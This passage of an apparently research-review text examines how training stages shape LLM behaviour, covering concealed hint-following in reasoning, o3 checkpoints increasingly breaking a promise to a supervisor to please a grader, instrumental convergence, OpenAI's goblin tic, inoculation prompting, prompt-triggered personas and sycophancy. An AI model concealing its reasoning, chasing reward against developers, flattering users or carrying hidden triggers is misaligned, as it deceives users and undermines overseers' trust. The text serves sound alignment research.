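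But the concealment rate covers only replies that followed the hint, and these became less common at each stage. Multiplying the two columns shows that concealed hint-following made up about 8% of all replies after SFT, 9% after DPO and 5% after reinforcement learning, while open hint-following fell from about 11% to 6% and then 5%. These figures are rough because the published concealment rates include a correction for chance. DPO may have removed mostly open cases and left concealed ones about as common as before. After reinforcement learning, 76% of the cases counted as concealed still mentioned the planted metadata somewhere in the reasoning but did not acknowledge that the answer relied on it.

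The base model's row is not usable because the model needed a different prompt with worked examples, and some of its "concealed" replies contained no reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues say they base no claim on that row, yet they write that SFT "essentially creates" hint-following, a claim that depends on comparing SFT with it.

A developer could test whether DPO itself increases concealment by training one copy of the SFT checkpoint with DPO and another with SFT on the chosen replies, using several seeds for each. If only the DPO copies concealed more, the contrast between chosen and rejected replies would be the likely cause. Running reinforcement learning directly on the SFT checkpoint would then show whether the final model's concealment came from DPO. Ettinger and colleagues trained models of both kinds at 7B, but they did so to compare benchmark scores.

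### Stage contrasts as observations

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, describe their stage comparison more cautiously. They pair several names with tasks in a prompt, add distracting text, and then ask the model for the task that belongs to one name. The OLMo 2 7B base model got 194 of 400 such questions wrong. The number fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

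Ravulapalli and Chadha call these figures "observational contrasts across stages" that do not isolate any training objective, so the figures don't establish that SFT taught the model to recall the pairs. The label fits the diversity and hint results equally well. For the recall result, a useful extra run would fine-tune the base model on chats that involve no recall. If errors fell almost as far, most of the improvement would come from learning to answer questions at all. To test the objective, the developer would also have to train the base model on the same examples with another method.

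A released lineage also usually contains only one run of each stage, so it can't show how much results vary between seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the SFT and DPO recipe of OLMo 2 1B with other seeds and found that the copies were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The repeats were not exact, because Ai2 had built the preference pairs around replies from its own SFT model, so the pairs were on-policy for that model but not for the copies.

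### Checkpoints within one run

Checkpoints from a single training run make a cleaner comparison. They share the same starting weights and training method, and differ mainly in how long they were trained and in the replies the model wrote during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. Ordinary tests can't show this, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend.

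The researchers therefore made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on its own set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

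| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so its large gap comes mostly from the drop to 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model honest, even though the same documents said the leadership did not care for it.

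Longer training could have widened the gap in other ways. A later checkpoint might absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so recall more of them. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and found none adequate. As a control, they also used documents that set two authorities other than the grader against each other over coding style, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. Those gaps changed comparatively little during the run, while the gaps involving the grader grew. This growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

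Unlike the Olmo 3 stages, this comparison keeps the method and starting model the same, but it still covers only one run. It shows that reward-seeking grew during training, but not that the reward caused the growth. To test that, a developer could train a copy of the early checkpoint for equally long with random rewards, then repeat both versions with new seeds. If reward-seeking grew only with the real reward, longer training alone could not explain the growth.

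Intermediate checkpoints can also show that a stage's effect depends on when the developers stopped training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 76 tasks to test Olmo 3 checkpoints for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue goals such as resources or self-preservation because they help with almost any other goal. Outputs showing this tendency appeared on 25% of tasks after SFT and 38% after DPO. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 46% at step 200, then fell to 12% by the end. Comparing only the DPO and final checkpoints would show a large drop, but if the developers had stopped at step 200, the same comparison would have shown a rise.

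The measuring tool also needs to be checked at every step. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an RL-Zero model through 2,400 steps of training on code, using a probe that reads the correct name–task pair from the model's activations. The accuracy of a probe fitted only to the base model fell from 86% to 71%. When they refitted the probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79%, so about half of the apparent decline came from using an outdated probe.

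## When a persona prompt is used during training

The persona tests described so far added a prompt to a finished model. Developers also use persona prompts during training, for instance to teach an assistant to play a character on request. Suppose the café assistant's developer puts the encouraging-friend persona in the model's input during reinforcement learning and rewards replies that suit it. The prompt affects which replies the model writes, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Deleting the prompt later doesn't undo the changes to the weights. Persona, data and optimizer have all acted through the same updates, so their effects don't divide cleanly.

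The developer can still find out whether the flattery depends on using the prompt in training, and whether it depends on including the prompt when the model is used. OpenAI had to work out something similar when its models began talking about goblins.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The counts showed that the habit went beyond a few memorable replies, but they did not show its cause, because a new model differs from the last one in many ways.

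The first clue to the source of the goblin mentions came with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)). OpenAI reasoned that if the mentions came from an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly.

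That argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out two simpler explanations. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction for "playful use of language", which might lead a model to mention goblins without any special training. Users who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. Running the same questions through the same weights with and without the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

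Neither explanation accounts well for an increase from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favored the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Since the comparisons were made within the same task, this preference can't be explained by the reward covering more tasks about fantasy.

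The comparison doesn't show that the reward favored the word "goblin" itself. A reply that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, so a reward for playfulness would score it higher anyway. The distinction makes little difference to what the model learns, since reinforcement learning amplifies whatever is over-represented among high-reward replies. But it matters for the fix, because a model that can no longer earn reward with goblins may switch to another creature. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

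OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward could not yet explain goblins elsewhere. The company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit had spread beyond the prompt. But equal proportional increases can be very different in absolute terms. If the rate under the prompt was 78 times as high during training too, doubling both rates would add 78 times as many mentions under the prompt. The interaction between prompt and training would then be large in percentage points but absent in ratios.

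A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data then found many examples with creature words. Developers sometimes reuse replies from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a model can pick up a tic by imitating an earlier model that learned it from a reward, even if its own training includes no persona reward.

OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. The persona prompt therefore did not have to be present during use for the mentions to appear. It still affected the earlier model, because mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026. If former Nerdy users then got the same kind of replies as everyone else, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds, based on the shares above.

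### What the goblin evidence lacks

OpenAI's account is persuasive, but it gives only relative changes. A 175% rise could mean that replies mentioning goblins went from four in a million to eleven in a million, or from four in a thousand to eleven in a thousand. Without absolute rates, nobody outside the company can tell how many of these mentions the prompt added and how many the training added.

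The account also lacks a retraining run in which only the reward changed. Some other part of the same training might have raised mentions everywhere, and Nerdy replies might have started from a higher level. The reward comparison makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the goblins disappear from a later model, either change could be responsible. Their effects could be separated with four training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and filtering or not filtering the SFT data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex. As with GPT-4o and Grok, the prompt suppressed a behavior it hadn't caused.

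### Moving a character from the prompt to the weights

Maiya and colleagues deliberately trained models to show a character without a prompt, whereas OpenAI's goblin behavior spread beyond its prompt by accident. An important difference in method is that only Maiya and colleagues' teacher model had the character's description in its prompt, so nothing in the student's input could indicate that the character should be played only on request.

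Maiya and colleagues call the DPO training on the teacher's replies "distillation". In a second stage, the student generated more training data about its new character. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests to reflect on this character, for example by writing its own encyclopedia entry, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then ran SFT on these 12,000 texts.

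They tested whether a classifier could still recognize a character after the model was told to stop role-playing. Trained models did better than prompted ones. The test also covered activation steering and distillation alone. Steering did much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Distillation followed by the second stage did better than distillation alone.

This test favors trained models because the instruction to "respond in a natural, genuine way" contradicts a system prompt that assigns a role, and a trained model has no such prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that a trained character is stronger than a prompted one in ordinary use.

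In a second, harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, the user asked for more, and the trained model continued. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on that continuation, where 1 means the classifier identified every character correctly. The last two columns show how often a judge model rated responses from full training as more coherent than those from the alternatives on ordinary requests.

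| Model | F1, distillation only | F1, full training | Beats prompting | Beats steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

The second stage clearly helped, but it added more training as well as a new kind of data. A control that used the same number of updates for more distillation would show whether the self-description data matters.

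Maiya and colleagues also let the models choose between pairs of traits to express, and ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" character. On this measure, the shared training recipe mattered more than the differences between the three companies' starting models.

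### How far a trained persona spreads

A persona in the weights can turn up in conversations unlike the ones that taught it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far it spreads from one subject to another. They ran SFT on five models with answers that showed an unsafe or a sycophantic persona on a single subject, such as medical or legal advice, and then tested the models on other subjects. Across many training settings, the two rates followed a simple rule:

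Φ⁻¹(rate on a new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The slope β measures how much of the change carries over. With β = 0.5, training that raises unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% might raise unsafe advice on home repairs from 16% to 31%.

For each pair of subjects, all five models fell close to the same line. When the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, which is a harder test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models did not fit the pattern. For example, when the training subject was extreme sports and the new subject was medicine, Olmo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

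Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another. The rates in the two subjects were nearly equal, so a model that flatters users in 60% of its legal answers will flatter them in roughly 60% of its financial ones. A developer who trains an encouraging persona on one subject can expect it to appear on the others.

In the study, changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. If a developer trains more gently and sees less unsafe advice on new subjects, the model has usually just learned less of the persona, with no change in how the persona spreads. Limiting the updates to a few layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when only the last three were. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

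All of these runs used SFT, so DPO and reinforcement learning might give different results. Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the subject of the question rather than the system prompt, whereas the goblin behavior spread from one system prompt to others.

### Inoculation prompting

A prompt in the training data can limit that second kind of spread. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary SFT, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always capitalize your responses", it learned to answer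 in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the capitals less surprising, so training changes the model less. SFT normally minimizes −log π(A | x), and with an instruction s in the input it minimizes −log π(A | s, x). As a simplification, suppose that a single number, the log-odds of writing in capitals, controls the habit, and let p be the resulting probability. Each example then raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the model uses capitals 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention Spanish, so each example still raises the log-odds of writing in Spanish by nearly the full amount.

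Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They trained models on the same examples with and without the instruction, using three seeds each, and tested all of them under a plain helpful-assistant prompt. Every example combined a wanted trait, such as writing in French, with an unwanted one. The table gives the average score for the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, and the share of the increase that the instruction prevented.

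| Unwanted trait | Before training | Trained without instruction | Trained with instruction | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 4.9 | 90.5 | 9.1 | 95% |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 71.6 | 20.2 | 80% |
| Sycophancy | 27.8 | 72.3 | 56.5 | 36% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 86.1 | 69.6 | 24% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 97.5 | 83.8 | 18% |
| Reckless financial advice | 8.0 | 94.5 | 84.2 | 12% |

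Within each row, the replies and the optimizer are the same. The first dataset raised the use of capitals by 86 points or by 4, depending on an instruction that was absent when the researchers tested the model. So a description of a dataset's effect is incomplete without the prompts that accompanied the examples.

The method did much better on style than on sycophancy or harmful advice. The rows mostly use different models, so the traits may not explain the whole contrast, but other studies also found sycophancy hard to reduce. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reduced it in a small model with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that a model must reject the user's false claim and give the right answer,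 not just stop agreeing, and inoculated models rarely did so.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced sycophancy much further by including some honest replies. They paired the 5% of examples without sycophancy with ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. The sycophancy score fell to 22.9, below the starting model's. The score was 47.1 when they used the same honest examples with the inoculation instruction and did not repeat them.

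### Is it the instruction or just a fixed prompt?

Any sentence that appears in every training example could have some of this effect, because the model may learn to show a trait only after that sentence, regardless of its content. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a trait trained with an arbitrary fixed prompt can fail to appear without it. Wanted traits can also weaken when the prompt is absent.

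An unrelated prompt in the same position controls for the effect of having any prompt there. Training on insecure code makes models give malicious answers on other subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working instruction but did not mention flawed code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong instructions did better than placebos and cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9B models from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

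The meaning of the instruction therefore matters in those settings. But Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the usual effect comes simply from having a fixed prompt. The amount seemed to depend heavily on the setup, so each new use of the method needs its own placebo.

### The training-by-use test

If a model scores low on a behavior when tested without the persona prompt, the behavior may be gone, or it may still appear when the prompt is used. To find out which, a developer can train one copy of the model with the prompt and another without it, then test each copy with and without the prompt.

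In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran all four conditions on GPT-4.1. They trained it on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The training prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their name and counted the replies that included "Hitler".

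| | No prompt at use | Prompt at use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the prompt | 31% | 0% |
| Trained with the prompt | near 0% | near 100% |

The prompt removed the persona from the copy trained without the prompt, but brought it out almost every time in the copy trained with the prompt. The interaction is 100 − 0 − 0 + 31, or about 131 percentage points. Someone would conclude that inoculation had cured the model if they tested only without the prompt, and that it had created the problem if they tested only with the prompt.

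For the café assistant, the four rates would point to different causes:

| Where flattery is high | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In both copies, but only with the prompt at use | The persona prompt |
| Only in the copy trained with the prompt, with or without it at use | A trained-in character that has spread beyond its prompt |
| Only in the copy trained with the prompt, and only with it at use | A character tied to its prompt |
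| In all four conditions | Something the copies share, such as the example replies or earlier training |

Dubiński and colleagues' Hitler result leaves out one of ten training runs, in which inoculation failed. Their test questions also included an unusual formatting instruction from the 90 training questions. Without that instruction, even the model trained in the ordinary way behaved normally.

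Results on one test prompt can't stand in for results on others, so each additional prompt has to be given to both the model trained with the inoculation prompt and the model trained without it. For example, some inoculated models also called themselves Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the seed. Models trained *without* the inoculation prompt did the same in 69% of replies, so this behavior alone is not evidence that inoculation made matters worse, even though it looks like a harmless phrase setting off a hidden persona.

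Wording is a poor guide to which prompts will bring a behavior back, so it is hard to choose which ones to test. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a 7B Qwen model against emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. The researchers then tried many other prompts. The prompts that brought back the most misalignment tended to produce activations similar to those from the inoculated training examples, with a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of wording. When the behavior was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer could use activations to pick the riskiest prompts to test, although the study doesn't show that the similarity causes the behavior to return.

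Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, try to keep users from finding the prompt. They replace the English instruction with a new token, train on it, and remove it before deployment. Their analysis indicates that the model still has the harmful behavior, but that triggering it requires an input users cannot type. The method worked on reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) but failed on sycophancy.

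The source of the training replies can also change the result. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When they used the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training replies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 12.1% and 12.0%. So the training-by-use test may give different results under methods that train on the model's own replies, but not for every model.

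### Why the goblins got out

OpenAI's evidence covers only the bottom row of the grid, which is models trained with the Nerdy reward and tested with and without the Nerdy prompt. Filling the top row would require testing a copy of the same model trained without that reward. Earlier releases are a poor substitute because so much else changed from one release to the next.

With inoculation, a model trained with a prompt for capital letters almost never used them without the prompt, whereas goblins still appeared without the Nerdy prompt. One possible reason for the difference is that the Nerdy prompt never asked for goblins. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the behavior before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The Nerdy prompt may have made goblins much more common than usual but still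 rare, in which case the model would have learned much of the behavior from the reward. The missing absolute rates would also help check this explanation.

The covariance formula for reinforcement learning leads to the same conclusion, since reward can't raise a rate that is already 100%. A developer could test this by training two copies with the same reward, one under the original Nerdy prompt and one under a version that also asks for a creature in every metaphor. The developer would then count how often each copy mentions goblins without a persona prompt. If the explicit request works as an inoculation, the second copy should mention them less often. But it would mention them far more often during training, so the developer would have to keep those replies out of the next model's SFT data.

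## A full attribution: where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have traced sycophancy to pretraining, SFT, human preferences and the text in the prompt. Their evidence includes almost every kind of test described so far, so sycophancy is a good case for trying out the whole procedure.

The best-known explanation is that people prefer replies that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and they sometimes dropped correct answers when the user doubted them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

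All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model used these features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

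Sharma and colleagues then optimized replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell, which fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues that optimization amplifies agreement only where agreeing replies already tend to score higher. Sharma and colleagues concluded in 2023 that human preferences were probably part of the cause, but they could not say how large a part without an otherwise similar assistant that had never learned from human feedback.

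Other early results pointed to pretraining. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions the user stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. But in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and argue that part of the dispute comes from how people measure sycophancy.

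### Gap, push and flip

Most studies count how often a model changes its answer. That count mixes how far the user's claim moves the model with how confident the model already was in its answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two using multiple-choice questions, where they can read off the probability the model gives each option. They show each question once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong.

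Take a question that the model gets right on its own. Let a be its answer and b the wrong option that the user names. Write p₀ for the probabilities without the user's sentence and p for the probabilities with it. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(b),

gap = log p(a) − log p(b),

push = gap₀ − gap.

The starting gap measures how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the user's, and the push is how much the sentence reduces that gap. The model flips when b becomes its top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the starting gap.

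Suppose a user asks two models for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think the answer is Sydney." In this invented example, the added sentence pushes both models toward Sydney by 1.5 in log-odds, which divides the odds of Canberra over Sydney by about 4.5.

| | Canberra at first | Sydney at first | Starting gap | Gap after the push | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely held answer | 60% | 30% | 0.7 | −0.8 | Sydney |
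| Firmly held answer | 98% | 1% | 4.6 | 3.1 | Canberra |

Someone who counted flips would call the second model more resistant to users, though the user's claim moved both models equally.

The difference matters because post-training makes models much firmer in their answers. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7–8B models on four question sets. Post-training multiplied the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four sets changed by only a few points. When the claim came before the question, the post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the claim shifted their preferences no less. Counting flips would therefore make post-training appear to reduce sycophancy.

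Firmness also has a drawback that doesn't show up when we count flips only on correct answers. A large lead makes it just as hard for a user to correct a wrong answer as to mistakenly overturn a right one.

### A claim in the prompt and an objection in conversation

Every base model moved toward whichever option the added sentence named. The researchers varied who made the claim, from a professor to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and ranked the sentences by how much they moved the model. For ten pairs of speakers, such as the professor and the unreliable stranger, they then checked whether each base model and its released descendant ranked the two in the same order. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and datasets. Models therefore defer to claims in the prompt before post-training, and in most lineages post-training makes the speaker's identity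 matter more.

Base models defer only modestly to a source, and much of their apparent deference is a response to seeing the letter B. The control sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, a claim by a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the control sentence's effect.

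Yao and colleagues got a different result when the user objected after the model had answered. The objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives neither a reason nor an alternative. To compare models fairly, they sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by how firmly the model held them. The base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. This comparison excludes the OLMo 2 base model, which stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

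After SFT, the models already often gave way when a user objected without giving a reason. In Tülu 3 this behavior peaked after SFT and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every training stage.

Objections changed far more answers when they named an alternative. The sentence "I think the answer is B" flipped 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at all three post-trained stages, while Qwen 2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter. But even without post-training, the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half its answers, regardless of how firm they were. The evidence that post-training is responsible is therefore clearer for bare objections than for objections that name an answer.

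The chat template doesn't explain these results, because the researchers ran the base models with the same templates as their post-trained versions. The main limitation is that each model had to answer with a single letter. A model that reasons first, or writes a paragraph of advice, might behave differently.

Much of the old dispute can be explained by a difference in method. Perez's team tested opinions stated in the prompt, while many later studies tested pushback during the conversation. This difference can't explain why nostalgebraist found so little agreement in OpenAI's base models, because that test also put the opinion in the prompt. That result may instead reflect differences between companies' base models.

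### Counting flips gives the opposite answer

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares base and post-trained models, and concludes that post-training is largely responsible even for deference to cues in the prompt. It uses seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier reply by the assistant. For each model, the table gives the number of questions it answered correctly without the cue but got wrong, in the direction of the cue, when the cue was added.

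| Family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Yao and colleagues' suggestion that flip counts and push measurements capture different things can't fully reconcile the two studies. A base model has smaller leads, so the same push should make it flip more often, as it did in their own data.

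The prompts or the table's use of counts may explain this. The table gives the number of flips rather than the rate, and a model can flip only on questions it first gets right, so a base model that handled the question format badly would have few chances to flip. The cues also differ, in that a fake earlier reply resembles a conversation more than a claim in a prompt does. OLMo 2's post-trained model followed the fake reply 99% of the time.

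Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the cues inside the base models. They fitted a probe to predict, from a base model's activations, whether its post-trained version would flip on a given prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe averaged 0.70 when the prompt contained a suggested answer and 0.54 without the suggestion. For the other cues, the average difference was only 0.03. The clearest trace in base models is therefore of the suggested answer, the cue that Yao and colleagues studied. Running both teams' measurements on the same prompts would show how much their results still conflict.

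Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues note that this may explain the exception in the Qwen row, though they can't test it. If it does, finding a behavior in a base model doesn't show that the behavior came from ordinary human text.

### Three pipelines, three tests

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three published tests to track sycophancy in three open models over the course of training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons correct answers to mathematics and medical questions under increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The opinion test, from Perez's 2022 work, measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated views. The advice test measures whether a model validates users' feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts their framing of a problem.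 All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
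| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference tuning, and preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the primary cause of sycophancy.

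The advice scores support them well, since almost the whole increase comes before preference tuning. The 92% figure is less convincing because it measures from zero, and the models start far above that. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score about 50%, and Tülu 3's base model scored 72.1%. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points by the end of DPO, and DPO supplied 7.2 of them, or 36%. Olmo 3's opinion score rose most during reinforcement learning, by 11.7 points. That stage included general chat as well as checkable problems, so the increase doesn't show that a checker rewards agreement.

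The pushback scores conflict with the finding that base models mostly keep their answers when challenged. In this test, base models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers, more than any later checkpoint of the same model in the table. The later rebuttals included reasons and citations, which might persuade a model that ignores a bare objection. Scoring may also have affected the results, because another model judged the free-form replies and base models often write malformed ones. Yao and colleagues mention a further study in which base models of 3–4B gave in to a bare challenge about half the time, so the wording of the rebuttals can't be the whole explanation.

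For SmolLM3, even whether SFT raises or lowers the pushback score depends on the starting point used for comparison. The score fell to 24.5% during mid-training, a phase between pretraining and SFT that uses a smaller, selected set of text. SFT then more than doubled it, although the table seems to show a decrease.

To find out why SFT matters, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly the training data activate it. SFT and preference data scored about equally on average in two of the three model families. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, so the researchers infer that SFT exposes them to more sycophancy.

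Exposure poorly predicts what preference tuning does, because DPO learns from the difference between two replies. In all three families, the chosen replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones. Rosser and Lee suspect that almost any chat data brings out a validating assistant. If so, the advice results may not depend on sycophantic SFT examples either.

Human preferences may also have entered these pipelines earlier. Much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. According to Blank and colleagues, language models or a simple rule about model size picked the winning replies for Tülu 3 and for nearly all of Olmo 3's pairs, so a small effect at those DPO stages is weak evidence of what RLHF on human votes would do.

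### Swapping the teachers

Blank and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of data and optimizer. Qwen3-32B wrote many of Olmo 3's chosen replies, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the matching rejected ones. Under pushback, the larger model drops correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

The researchers trained Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint with DPO on these pairs twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The starting checkpoint gave up 12% of its correct answers. The original labels raised this to 35%, and the reversed labels lowered it to 0.6%. The prompts, replies, optimizer and starting weights were the same in both runs, so the labels caused the difference.

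Next they trained 15 student models on replies from other pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This fits the DPO formula from Pan and colleagues, which also depends on a ratio between chosen and rejected replies.

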